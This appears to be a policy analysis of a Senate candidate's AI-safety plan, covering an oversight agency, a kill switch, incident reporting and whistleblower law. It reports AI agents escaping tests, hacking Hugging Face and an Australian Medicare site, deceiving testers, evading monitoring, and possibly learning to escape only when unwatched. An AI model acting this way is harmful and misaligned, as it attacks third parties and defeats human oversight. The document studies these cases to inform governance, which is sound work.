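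Companies have improved their alarms since then, but not enough to rely on. OpenAI says its new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. Staff must now pause the agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten attempts to catch each one. It missed half of the attacks in all ten attempts and caught only eight in all ten. Gates is right that monitoring is the more urgent problem, but this doesn't justify waiting to build the switch, which would be much harder to add after AI had learned to resist it.

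### From a testing body to a regulator

In June El-Sayed wanted an "FDA-style agency" to evaluate frontier models before companies deployed them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies can sell in the United States. The agency in his October plan would have much more power. It could inspect laboratories, block releases, and order a pause or a shutdown. These powers would let it deal with models that a company uses only internally, which an agency that tests models before deployment might never see.

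Unlike El-Sayed's agency, the federal center that OpenAI proposed in June could not block a release. It would test every frontier model beforehand, but a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that such a testing requirement would be only as strong as the center's staff and tools. Anthropic's proposal was closer to El-Sayed's, since it would let the government block or reverse deployments that failed its tests.

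El-Sayed's agency would also need enough staff, because a slow agency with the power to block releases could hold up safe models for months. Under OpenAI's plan, a slow agency would instead let untested models through. Critics at AEI, a conservative think tank, expect mandatory government vetting to do little for security and greatly harm innovation and competition.

El-Sayed also wants action to be automatic when tests reveal a danger. This would keep officials from ignoring a bad result to protect a well-connected company. But tests produce false alarms. If an agency ran 20 independent tests on a safe model, each with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging it, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. A first bad result should therefore probably trigger a short hold and a second test, not a shutdown.

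Automatic rules also need a number that triggers them, and Khan finds that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. The agency could start with better-understood dangers such as hacking, by testing whether a model can break into a realistic copy of a company's network without help.

The requirement to publish exemptions is simpler and would be useful immediately. When the Commerce Department let trusted partners back onto Mythos 5 in June, the public could not easily tell who was on the list or why. El-Sayed's rule would require the agency to disclose any exemption, so companies could at least see whether a competitor was getting special treatment.

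### Lessons from drug and nuclear regulation

Drug companies pay for and run most of the trials of their own drugs, contrary to a claim in El-Sayed's June platform. Abdul for Senate argued there that AI companies shouldn't test their own models because "we don't let pharmaceutical companies test their own drugs". The October plan's burden of proof is closer to how drug regulation works. AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, sees putting that burden on companies before release as an advantage of the FDA model, though it warns that compliance could become a formality.

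The burden of proof works for drugs partly because the FDA can observe what it regulates. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this kind of system "approval regulation". A company must run certain tests, and the government bases its licensing decision partly on the results. This assumes that regulators can measure the product's risks, observe its development and testing, and stop the company from doing things they haven't approved. Carpenter and Ezell argue that frontier AI doesn't fully meet these assumptions. For example, a drug's chemical formula stays the same after approval, while an AI company can retrain its model or give it new tools every few weeks. El-Sayed would have to say which changes need a new approval.

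The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, may be a better model. A company needs the NRC's permission both to build a reactor and to run it, and the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant. An AI agency could likewise approve large training runs in advance and station inspectors inside AI laboratories. This would work better than the FDA's approach for AI that is dangerous before it is sold. But the number of nuclear plants changes slowly and their designs are well understood, while AI inspectors would have to examine systems that even their developers do not fully understand.

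The Cato Institute (2026) considers FDA-style approval a bad way to govern AI, but says it at least offers due process and some predictability, which the institute finds missing from the White House's case-by-case decisions.

### Who would pay and who would work there

Industry fees would protect the agency if Congress tried to cut its funding. Such fees supply nearly half of the FDA's budget and nearly all of the NRC's. But the agency could start to see the companies as customers. The FDA negotiates its drug fees with the industry every five years and agrees to review deadlines in return, which gives the industry a chance to push for faster approvals.

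This danger would be greater for AI because there are so few companies: Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If five companies split a $500 million budget equally, losing one would cost the agency $100 million. Fees for reviewing new models would be even worse, because the agency would lose income whenever it ordered a pause. An annual charge based on each company's compute or revenue would avoid this, as long as Congress set the rate and the companies had no say in how the agency spent the money.

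Hiring would be harder than raising money. The FDA can recruit from medical schools and the NRC can hire people who ran reactors in the Navy, but most people with experience building frontier AI work for the companies the agency would regulate. Most federal salaries stop at around $200,000 a year, and AI companies can pay several times as much. Khan points out that the government lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the talent. An agency without its own experts would depend on the companies to explain their technology, and would probably adopt the companies' view of what is safe.

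El-Sayed would never let the agency's officials "cash in" on the companies they regulate. Banning them from owning AI stocks is an easy decision. A lifetime ban on working in the industry would make hiring much harder, because a 30-year-old researcher might have to give up the best-paid part of a career to spend three years in government. The plan could ban senior officials for life and make technical staff wait a year or two before joining the industry. Some testers might still go easy on a future employer, but that risk is better than being unable to hire testers.

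### Whether a cabinet agency can be independent

El-Sayed wants the agency to be both "cabinet-level" and "independent", which is hard to achieve in the legal sense of "independent". Lawyers call an agency independent when the president can't fire its leaders over policy disagreements, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. But the president can fire cabinet secretaries at any time. In everyday language, the two terms might mean that the agency is important and that AI companies don't control it.

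The Supreme Court has made legal independence almost impossible for an agency like this one. On 29 June, the day El-Sayed released his first AI platform, the Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a good reason. It overruled a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect them from such firings. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who use that power must answer to the president. The three dissenting justices argued that the decision unsettled more than a century of law and practice.

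The Court did not fully define executive power, but that power includes writing binding rules for private companies, deciding cases against them and suing them on behalf of the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Blocking a release or ordering a shutdown is clearly executive power too. If Congress protected the agency's head from being fired, the courts would almost certainly strike down the protection. The new department in the Sanders and Casar bill would have the same problem.

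The Federal Reserve, which El-Sayed cited as a precedent in June, is the one major exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day, the Court upheld protections for the Fed's governors because the United States has a tradition of keeping monetary policy out of politics, going back to its first national banks. An AI agency would have no such history. The exception probably doesn't cover the NRC either, and Trump had already fired one of its commissioners in 2025.

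Avachat quotes Trump calling the existential threat from AI a "hoax". A president who believed that could fire the agency's head and appoint someone who agreed. A president could also use the agency against a company he disliked, as some people suspected in June, and the power to order shutdowns would make that danger much more serious.

El-Sayed's outside scientific board would not solve the problem. He wants people outside the agency to choose the board, which would "manage its governance", but he doesn't say what that means. If the board could overrule the agency's head on releases, it would be using executive power, and the president could probably fire its members. If it only gave advice, Congress might be able to protect its members from being fired, but the agency could ignore their advice. The board could still be useful if the law made it publish its advice and made the agency explain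 in public why it disagreed.

Congress has better options. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present before an agency acts, or require more than a simple majority of votes. Either would mean replacing El-Sayed's cabinet secretary with a commission. If the commission had five members and releasing a frontier model took four votes, a president with three allies on it would still need one more vote. The law would have to require four votes, not four fifths of the members in office, or the president could fire the opponents and leave their seats empty.

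The default when the agency does nothing may matter even more. If companies can release a model unless the agency objects, a president can remove the check by firing the commissioners. Firing them would instead stop every release if companies needed approval first, and the industry would quickly demand replacements. El-Sayed's rule that developers must prove safety points toward requiring approval. Emergency shutdowns need a different rule, because waiting for four votes could take too long. One official could order a shutdown for a few days, with a court deciding whether to extend it.

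## The October plan: breach reporting, whistleblowers and the remaining measures

As Avachat sets out, El-Sayed would give developers 24 hours to alert the government if their AI breaks out of a test, obtains "access it was never given" or misleads the people testing it. He also wants the public to be notified.

El-Sayed's rule would cover events even if they did no harm. This is its main strength, because a harmless escape can be a warning. The rule would probably have required OpenAI to report the escapes its staff saw in late May, about six weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

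For now, AI companies mostly decide what to disclose, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and disclosed it only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

Public notice would have ended that silence, but it shouldn't always come within 24 hours. If an agent gets in through a security flaw that nobody has fixed, announcing the details would help other attackers use it. Security researchers usually tell the affected company first and publish after the repair. El-Sayed's rule could likewise require immediate notice to the government and public notice after a fixed number of days.

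In its June platform, Abdul for Senate modeled incident reporting on how drug companies report side effects. That model suits harm to ordinary users. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many AI risks depend heavily on context and may appear only after release, so earlier tests will miss them. The October rule would catch very little of this harm. It would miss a chatbot that kept giving dangerous medical advice, for example, because the chatbot would not have escaped, broken in anywhere or deceived a tester. El-Sayed presumably wants both systems, since the October plan adds to the June one.

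### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a website that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The government learned of the breach in September, a month after OpenAI did, through a message OpenAI sent to a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta recount. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

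The breach fits El-Sayed's second trigger, since nobody had given the agent access. His wording doesn't say whether the 24 hours start when a breach happens or when it is discovered. If they started when the breach happened, OpenAI would have missed the deadline in June, before anyone there knew about it. A workable law would almost have to count from discovery, which puts the deadline in August. Australia could then have learned of the breach about a month earlier than it did, but still about two months after it happened.

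So the 24-hour rule would have fixed only the shorter part of the delay. It could even make the longer part worse, because a company that doesn't look for breaches never starts the clock. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses the Australian case. In its advice to California, the group, which studies AI law, sensibly proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. A company that had failed to check its agents' records for two months could then be penalized for that alone.

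Congress would also have to define discovery. Suppose an engineer notices a strange login on Monday, a colleague traces it to an AI agent on Wednesday, and the lawyers confirm a breach the following Tuesday. The report could be due on Tuesday, on Thursday or on Wednesday of the next week, depending on which event counts as discovery. OpenAI has apologized to Australia and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first. That suggests counting from the first Wednesday, when the company has good reason to believe that its agent got in but doesn't yet know everything.

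Another problem is that El-Sayed would have developers alert "the government", presumably the American one. Australia would have benefited only if American officials had passed the warning on. A duty to tell the victim directly would be more useful, whether the victim is a foreign health department or a company in Ohio.

### How other reporting rules compare

El-Sayed's deadline is shorter than the general deadlines in the main American and European rules, but the rules on which events must be reported matter more, because the deadline applies only to those events.

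| Rule | Deadline | What developers must report | Does it cover the Australian breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Sayed's plan | 24 hours | Escapes from tests, access never given, deception of testers | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | Loss of control, deception of the developer, unauthorized access to model weights, and one other trigger | Probably |
| Moran's bill | 7 days | Attempts to evade oversight or bypass safeguards, unauthorized access to weights, and other incidents | Possibly |
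| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Mainly events that have already injured people | Almost certainly not |
| New York and Illinois laws, from 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same events as California | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Serious incidents, which may include cyberattacks | Unclear |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to El-Sayed's rule. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, explains that three of the bill's four triggers for reporting require no harm. The institute reads "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, but wants the sponsors to write that reading into the bill. The reporting duty would apply to any developer that trains a model with more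 than 10^26 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue.

Moran's bill gives companies a week to report to the Commerce Department, which would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to Congress, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. A week is a long time in an emergency, given that the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days.

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and large developers also have to report on the risks of their internal models every three months, according to METR (2026). But the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. A developer has to report a foreign government's theft of model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Only one category doesn't depend on injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only where the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".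 A company can nearly always argue that its model's behavior didn't demonstrate such a risk. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the state's definition.

California may fix this, as the governor's office has issued an executive order telling a state agency to recommend a definition that would cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack. LawAI wants the state to drop the judgment about catastrophic risk and instead list events that anyone can observe, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model getting around its developer's controls. LawAI also wants the reporting duty to cover all of a frontier developer's models. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the model mainly responsible for the July attack was large enough to fall under SB 53.

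The FRONTIER Act would override the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois. This would probably improve incident reporting, since the federal triggers are much broader. But if California adopted LawAI's recommendations first, the federal law might replace a stronger rule with a weaker one.

The European Union's law defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI products and never adapted it to the models those products run on. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so hacking a website might not count. The European Commission says that serious cybersecurity breaches do count, but its guidance doesn't bind the courts. The law may also leave out models that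 a company has never put on the European market.

OpenAI's behavior shows how much discretion this leaves companies. It reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. It hasn't said whether it reported the Australian breach. The AI Office judged the Hugging Face report insufficient and began looking into the attack. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

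### Too many reports, and too few

El-Sayed's triggers are so broad that they could flood the agency with trivial reports. Researchers often try to make a model lie to study when it does. If a laboratory ran 50,000 such tests a day and the model lied in one of every thousand, the laboratory would have to send the government 50 reports a day. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by exempting tests designed to provoke deception. El-Sayed should probably copy that exemption, but the results are still useful, so companies could send them in a quarterly summary.

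"Access it was never given" is harder to define. Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a train, and the agent finds and uses the customer's saved password. Nobody gave the agent the password, but the customer may be pleased, and the developer may never hear about it. A law could limit the reporting trigger to computers or accounts that belong to someone other than the customer, which would cover the Hugging Face and Australian website cases but not the train booking.

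These definitions can take years to settle. Khan points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks, and four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition. El-Sayed's agency would face the same arguments from companies with large legal departments, about technology that changes much faster than power plants do.

Staggered deadlines would reduce the burden. Under European cybersecurity rules, organizations in important industries must give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Drug companies must report serious, unexpected side effects quickly and can save most of the others for periodic reports. An AI developer could likewise send a few sentences on the first day and correct them later, since its early findings may well be wrong.

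Too few reports would be worse than too many. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* cites aviation, where pilots who promptly report a near miss usually escape discipline, which gives them a reason not to hide it. LawAI suggests a similar "safe harbor" for AI companies. El-Sayed might find it hard to promise leniency to companies he describes as out of control, but the protection could cover honest reports of near misses without excusing a company that had ignored earlier warnings.

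Pressure to report could also change the models for the worse. If every escape means a federal report, developers will train their models to stop escaping. That training might work, or it might teach a model to attempt escape only when it detects no monitoring. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that both results would lead to fewer reports. A drop in reports would therefore be weak evidence that AI was getting safer, unless the agency also ran its own tests.

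The agency would need investigators for the same reason. Under the FRONTIER Act, a report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Officials would have no power to demand documents. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and wants mandatory reporting and the power to investigate. El-Sayed's plan is stronger than the bill here because his agency could inspect laboratories.

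Investigators also need the backing of a law. The federal government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board under an executive order in 2022 to investigate major hacks. The board produced a useful report on an intrusion at Microsoft, but it could not compel anyone to testify. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025, while it was still investigating a breach of American telephone companies.

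### Warning about a danger that is legal

One reason for the whistleblower protections in El-Sayed's plan is that a company can break a reporting rule by keeping quiet, and often only its employees will know. Another, given by LawAI, is that the people who helped build a model are often the only ones who know enough to see what is wrong with it.

Existing law gives these people little protection. If an OpenAI engineer had realized in early July that the agents could get out of their test, warned a government official and been fired for it, she might have had no case. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but it protects only government employees. Private workers are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right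 on Its First Try*, which uses a similar example. No federal law clearly forbids running a badly secured test, even though doing so is dangerous.

Other laws would protect her only if her report happened to involve a violation they cover. Many states protect employees who report fraud, theft or other violations of state law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects workers at publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains. The engineer might have a claim if her company was publicly traded and had told investors that its tests were secure. She would have less protection if it had told them nothing, even though the danger would be the same.

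She couldn't easily argue that she was reporting a hacking crime either, because the main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. Fischer and Presta find that when an AI agent breaks into a computer unprompted, no one is clearly responsible.

SB 53 partly fills the gap in California. It protects some employees who warn of a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must also come about in one of several listed ways. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, recommends leaving the list open because legislators may not have thought of the next danger.

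The bigger weakness is that the protections cover only some employees. Late amendments narrowed them, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law's final text covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes safety researchers, but a programmer who comes across such a risk while fixing a server may not qualify.

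El-Sayed's reporting rule would itself help whistleblowers. It would make hiding an escape illegal, so an employee who exposed a hidden escape would be reporting a violation. California already protects employees who report violations of state or federal law. The rule would not help an employee who warns of an escape before it happens, which is the most valuable kind of warning.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

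A bill in Congress would cover the engineer. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, according to the National Whistleblower Center, which is campaigning for the bill. The American Prospect says two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, joined him.

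The bill would protect people who report an "AI violation" or a security weakness that could let outsiders steal a company's AI technology. According to CITP Blog's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, an AI violation includes any breach of federal law involving AI and any inadequate response to a concrete and specific risk to public safety, public health or national security. The second part of that definition would protect people who report dangers that aren't illegal.

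The words "concrete and specific" would still exclude some warnings. An engineer who could describe how agents might escape from a particular test would have a good claim to protection. Coxon's public warning that AI could kill everyone was much more general. He also posted it on X, while the bill covers reports to the authorities and within the company, so it probably wouldn't have protected him even if he had stayed in his job.

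Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back, along with compensation and twice their lost pay. AIWI thinks the bill should also explicitly cover equity, which matters a great deal at AI companies. If a company fired a researcher for speaking up when she had a $400,000 salary and $3 million in shares due to vest in a few months, and she won her case a year later, she would get $800,000 in double back pay. Unless the court also compensated her for the shares, she would have lost far more than she recovered.

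AIWI also wants the bill to protect anyone with access to a system under a written agreement. That would include outside evaluators such as METR's staff, who may see things that employees are afraid to report. It also wants fines for retaliation of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, because under the current text a company pays only what it owes the whistleblower. An $800,000 award is too small to deter a company with $50 billion in revenue, for which the maximum fine would be $500 million.

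A whistleblower law aimed at one industry has good precedents. Congress protected whistleblowers in nuclear energy in 1978 and at airlines in 2000, as The National Law Review points out. Both industries have technical dangers that outsiders can't easily see. The AI bill had not become law by autumn 2026 and will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first. El-Sayed could cosponsor a new version in his first weeks in office, and it may be among the easier parts of his plan to pass because the current bill has support from both parties.

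A reporting law could also include the protections. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act had strong whistleblower provisions, but its sponsors left them out of the bill they introduced. The bill would let any member of the public confidentially report an incident to the government, but an employee who did so could lose her job for it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that restoring the protections would take a four-line amendment.

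Employers have reason to worry about what whistleblowers might take with them. A model's weights can be worth billions of dollars, and a detailed account of a security flaw can help someone exploit it. Federal trade secret law already lets employees disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who warns about a danger that breaks no law could therefore lose her job and be sued over trade secrets.

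Congress could protect both employees and secrets by specifying what a report may contain. An employee can describe how agents might escape without copying the model or its training code, so the law could protect the description while keeping the copying illegal. Grassley's bill allows reports to a wide range of federal bodies, which makes reporting easier for a frightened employee, but an ordinary congressional office is not a suitable place to keep instructions for breaking into a frontier laboratory. Congress could also set up one secure office to receive technical details.

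## Reactions, the election and the prospects in Congress

El-Sayed published "AI Under Control" three weeks before the election, and it seems to have received little press coverage. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, ran a sympathetic report the same day. According to the two websites' timestamps, the report came out seven minutes before the plan, so the campaign probably shared the text in advance.

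AI came up in the days that followed, but other subjects got more attention. Both candidates took questions on it at the Detroit Economic Club on 20 October, according to CBS News (*Abdul El-Sayed, Mike Rogers answer questions about AI, lowering housing costs*, 2026). Their final debate was the next night. Chakraborty summarized it as a clash over patriotism, the economy, health care and Iran (*El Sayed, Rogers clash over MAGA, Muslim Brotherhood in final debate*, 2026).

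El-Sayed's June platform was easier for conservatives to criticize than his October plan. Le Mahieu, in *The Bernie Sanders Proposal Not Extreme Enough For Abdul El-Sayed*, called public ownership of AI companies a "scheme" and emphasized that El-Sayed wanted to take it further. The most useful criticism of the October plan is directed at the Sanders and Casar bill, which has the same main problem, a ban that could cover models people already use. OpenAI's view of a mandatory freeze was predictable, since Altman had said in September that pacing did not mean stopping.

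### Rogers on AI

Rogers, a former FBI agent who once chaired the House Intelligence Committee, thought the main danger was losing to China. In Rogers for Senate's *Rogers Applauds White House AI Framework That Establishes Global Leadership*, he endorsed the AI framework that the White House released in March, saying, "The choice is simple: lead the charge or fall behind." He expected a single national framework to "supercharge innovation". The protections he mentioned were for children online and for communities facing higher electric bills. He did not mention AI escaping its developers' control.

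Rogers moved much closer to El-Sayed on data centers. In July he told a Detroit television station that communities should be free to accept data centers and should get a "direct benefit" if they did. On 20 August he said, "I think we need to take a pause, probably." He wanted a one-year moratorium in Michigan while the state set up a fair approval process, but he opposed a federal ban. Cama (2026), in *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium*, called this a "massive shift" that separated Rogers from most of his party. El-Sayed replied on X with a raised-eyebrow emoji.

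Rogers had good political reasons to move. An August poll found that 62% of likely Michigan voters opposed data center development in the state (Allnutt, 2026, *El-Sayed, Rogers face voter opposition to data centers in crucial Senate race*). That same month, the committee that works to elect Republican senators warned the technology industry that data centers were hurting Republican Senate candidates.

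By late August, both candidates wanted to pause new data centers in Michigan. Keith reported that El-Sayed had said at his Saline rally that officials could not approve any more without "federal-level guardrails". The candidates' positions diverged again in October, when El-Sayed's plan called for a national halt tied to a freeze on frontier AI, which Rogers had not supported.

### The "fearmongering" remark

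In the plan, Avachat writes that Rogers dismissed concerns about AI as "fearmongering". Rogers did use the word, but he was joking. Heartland Signal obtained a recording of the remarks, which he made to College Republicans at Oakland University on 17 March (*Mike Rogers falls for AI hoax seconds after dismissing tech fears*, 2026). He told the students that people were probably frightening them with talk that AI would kill them, take their jobs and "stuff you in a trunk", then complained about "the fearmongering of all of that A.I. stuff".

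Rogers's joke suggests that he didn't take the fears very seriously, but he made it about four months before the Hugging Face attack and almost six months before Coxon resigned, so it is poor evidence of what he thought about either event. Seconds after the joke, he told the students about a video of autonomous Chinese robot soldiers that he had found "a little terrifying". The video was an AI-generated fake, but he apparently did fear AI in the hands of the Chinese military. His campaign did not immediately respond to Heartland Signal.

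### Rogers's investments and donors

El-Sayed's other charge is that Rogers had up to $2.6 million invested in companies that stood to benefit from the AI and data center boom. The figure comes from the news outlet The Lever, which analyzed Rogers's financial disclosure and estimated the investments at $1.7 million to $2.6 million. The estimate is a range because candidates disclose most investments in ranges. Extracts from the analysis appear in the Michigan Democratic Party's *New report Mike Rogers stands to make a fortune*.

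The estimate covers many kinds of companies. Rogers and his wife had investments in cybersecurity firms that use AI, a quantum computing company and funds run by Forgepoint Capital, a venture capital firm he advised. Many of these businesses might do well if AI does, but so might much of the economy. A cybersecurity firm could also gain from tougher AI rules if those rules made companies spend more on security.

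Rogers's clearest link to data centers was a holding of between $100,001 and $250,000 in a Blackstone property trust. Data centers made up 29% of the trust's portfolio, so his share of them was worth roughly $29,000 to $72,500. Blackstone was also helping to develop a $16 billion data center near Ann Arbor. The holding was a conflict of interest because Rogers wanted faster permits for data centers, but it was worth far less than $2.6 million. His later call for a moratorium went against that interest, at least in Michigan.

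Rogers's campaign did not respond to The Lever. Allnutt reported that El-Sayed's own holdings were limited to mutual funds. Many mutual funds own shares in Microsoft, Google or Nvidia, so El-Sayed may have had some money in AI too, but he would not have chosen the companies himself.

The Lever also counted about $148,000 in donations to Rogers from people with investments in AI and data centers. Seven Blackstone executives gave a total of $34,500, and the investors Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss gave $14,000. Most wealthy investors now own something related to AI, so it is hard to tell whether AI was their reason for giving.

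The total was also tiny for a race this expensive. The Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC allied with the Republican leader John Thune, announced that it was reserving $45 million of advertising to support Rogers, according to Newsmax's *Fmr Rep. Rogers*. That is about 300 times the total. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts if it doesn't coordinate with the candidate. The fund supports Republicans generally, and a full count of AI money in the race would require tracing its donors and any spending by the industry's own groups.

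El-Sayed had reason to expect such spending. In June an AI super PAC spent millions to keep Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, out of Congress. El-Sayed's platform went much further than that law. He said he wasn't afraid of the industry's groups.

### Trump's position

Avachat also quotes Trump calling the existential threat from AI a "SICK conspiracy" and a "hoax". The plan links to sources for both charges against Rogers but gives no source, date or occasion for Trump's words. The context matters because Trump might reject predictions of extinction but still accept that AI agents can hack a hospital.

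Trump's administration has acted as if some of the dangers are real. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June because people might use them for hacking, and it has asked companies for safety commitments. But these steps were about security and ordinary company controls, so Trump could support them and still think the risk of human extinction is a fantasy. His remark at the United Nations about winning superintelligence suggests that he wants the United States to build it.

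### The certified result

Michigan certified El-Sayed's victory on 23 November. More than 4.8 million people voted, a record for a midterm election in the state, according to the Michigan Secretary of State's *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies record-breaking 2026 General Election* (2026). Candidates had until 25 November to request a recount. Jackson (2026) reported in *Michigan certifies November election results after record-breaking turnout* that no petitions had arrived by the afternoon of the certification.

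El-Sayed can't reasonably claim that Michigan voted for a pause, because his campaign was mainly about other issues. Democrats also did well across the country, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, so a Democrat running for an open seat in a closely divided state had help unrelated to AI.

The data center issue may well have won El-Sayed some votes. Semafor's *Progressives’ Midwest insurgency is powered by the growing data center backlash* reported in July that the backlash was helping left-wing candidates who opposed the projects outright. But a voter who hates a nearby data center may have no opinion on superintelligence, and Rogers had made the issue harder to use against himself. To show that concern about AI won El-Sayed votes, an exit poll would have to find both that people who worried about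 AI favored him and that they would otherwise have voted differently.

### What the national polls measure

Two national polls from that autumn show that many Americans worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. A September Quinnipiac poll found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*.

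Both polls were taken before El-Sayed's plan existed, so neither measured support for it. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want a legal freeze, or might be satisfied if companies spent longer on testing. The Quinnipiac figure combines people who are very worried with those who are only somewhat worried, and the second group may not want to give up better medical software to avoid a small risk. Support for a pause would probably depend on whether the question mentioned China.

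The polls still matter for Congress because concern about AI is bipartisan. A Republican senator who votes for a reporting rule or a kill switch is unlikely to anger many voters. But senators also know that people can worry about AI and still vote on other issues, such as the price of groceries.

### The White House Accord

The White House, meanwhile, was relying on voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies and Trump signed on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls, meaning a company's own procedures for catching mistakes and misconduct, are due by 31 January 2027.

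The name is confusing because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. An executive order signed the same day told federal agencies to do the same, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*, but it did not change the legal definition. If El-Sayed's ban on superintelligence used the word in the administration's sense, it would outlaw all AI, including spam filters.

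El-Sayed would give inspectors the legal power to enter laboratories and block releases. Auditors under the Accord have no such power, and they work for the companies they audit. Companies also hire their financial auditors, but federal law makes it illegal to mislead those auditors. A company that misled an AI auditor would be breaking a promise to the White House, and the administration would have to decide whether to respond.

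The Accord does have the advantage of already existing. Its first deadline comes three days before El-Sayed takes his seat, while his agency would need a law, a budget and staff. The Accord could also fix some of what went wrong in July, when OpenAI's staff let the test continue after an alarm. A good standard would specify who must stop a test after such an alarm, and an auditor could check whether they did.

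Companies will probably use the Accord to argue that Congress doesn't need to act. El-Sayed could instead treat it as a trial run. If auditors get full access to internal models and publish what they find, Congress could copy the standards into law and apply them to companies that never signed. If the auditors get little access, he will have a much stronger argument for government inspectors than he had in October.

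### The votes El-Sayed would need

Democrats take control of Congress in January, which will make it easier for AI bills to get a hearing. Their committee chairs will decide which bills to consider and can subpoena documents such as the framework the White House finished in August but did not publish. El-Sayed will also have allies, including a congresswoman who, Tom's Hardware reported, called for a superintelligence ban and a pause on advanced AI soon after the election.

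But Democrats will almost certainly still need Republican votes in the Senate. They and the independents who side with them had 47 seats before the election, so they would have had to gain 13 to reach the 60 needed to end debate on a bill. No party had gained that many seats in one election since 1958. With 52 seats, for example, Democrats would need eight Republicans to end debate and 15 to override a veto.

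El-Sayed would like to remove the first of these obstacles, the filibuster, which lets senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. He and both of his primary rivals agreed in May that it "must go", according to Detroit Regional Chamber's *Senate Race Tightens Ahead of August Primary* (2026). A simple majority of senators could end it, but that would do very little for the AI plan while Trump is president, because he could veto any bill that passed. It would also make the plan easier to undo, since a later Republican majority could abolish the safety agency with 51 Senate votes.

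Congress can already use budget reconciliation to pass some tax and spending measures without 60 Senate votes. El-Sayed might be able to use it for his automation levy or the industry fees that would fund the agency. A pause on AI development would not qualify, because the Senate's rules exclude measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A reconciliation bill also needs the president's signature.

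### Which parts could pass

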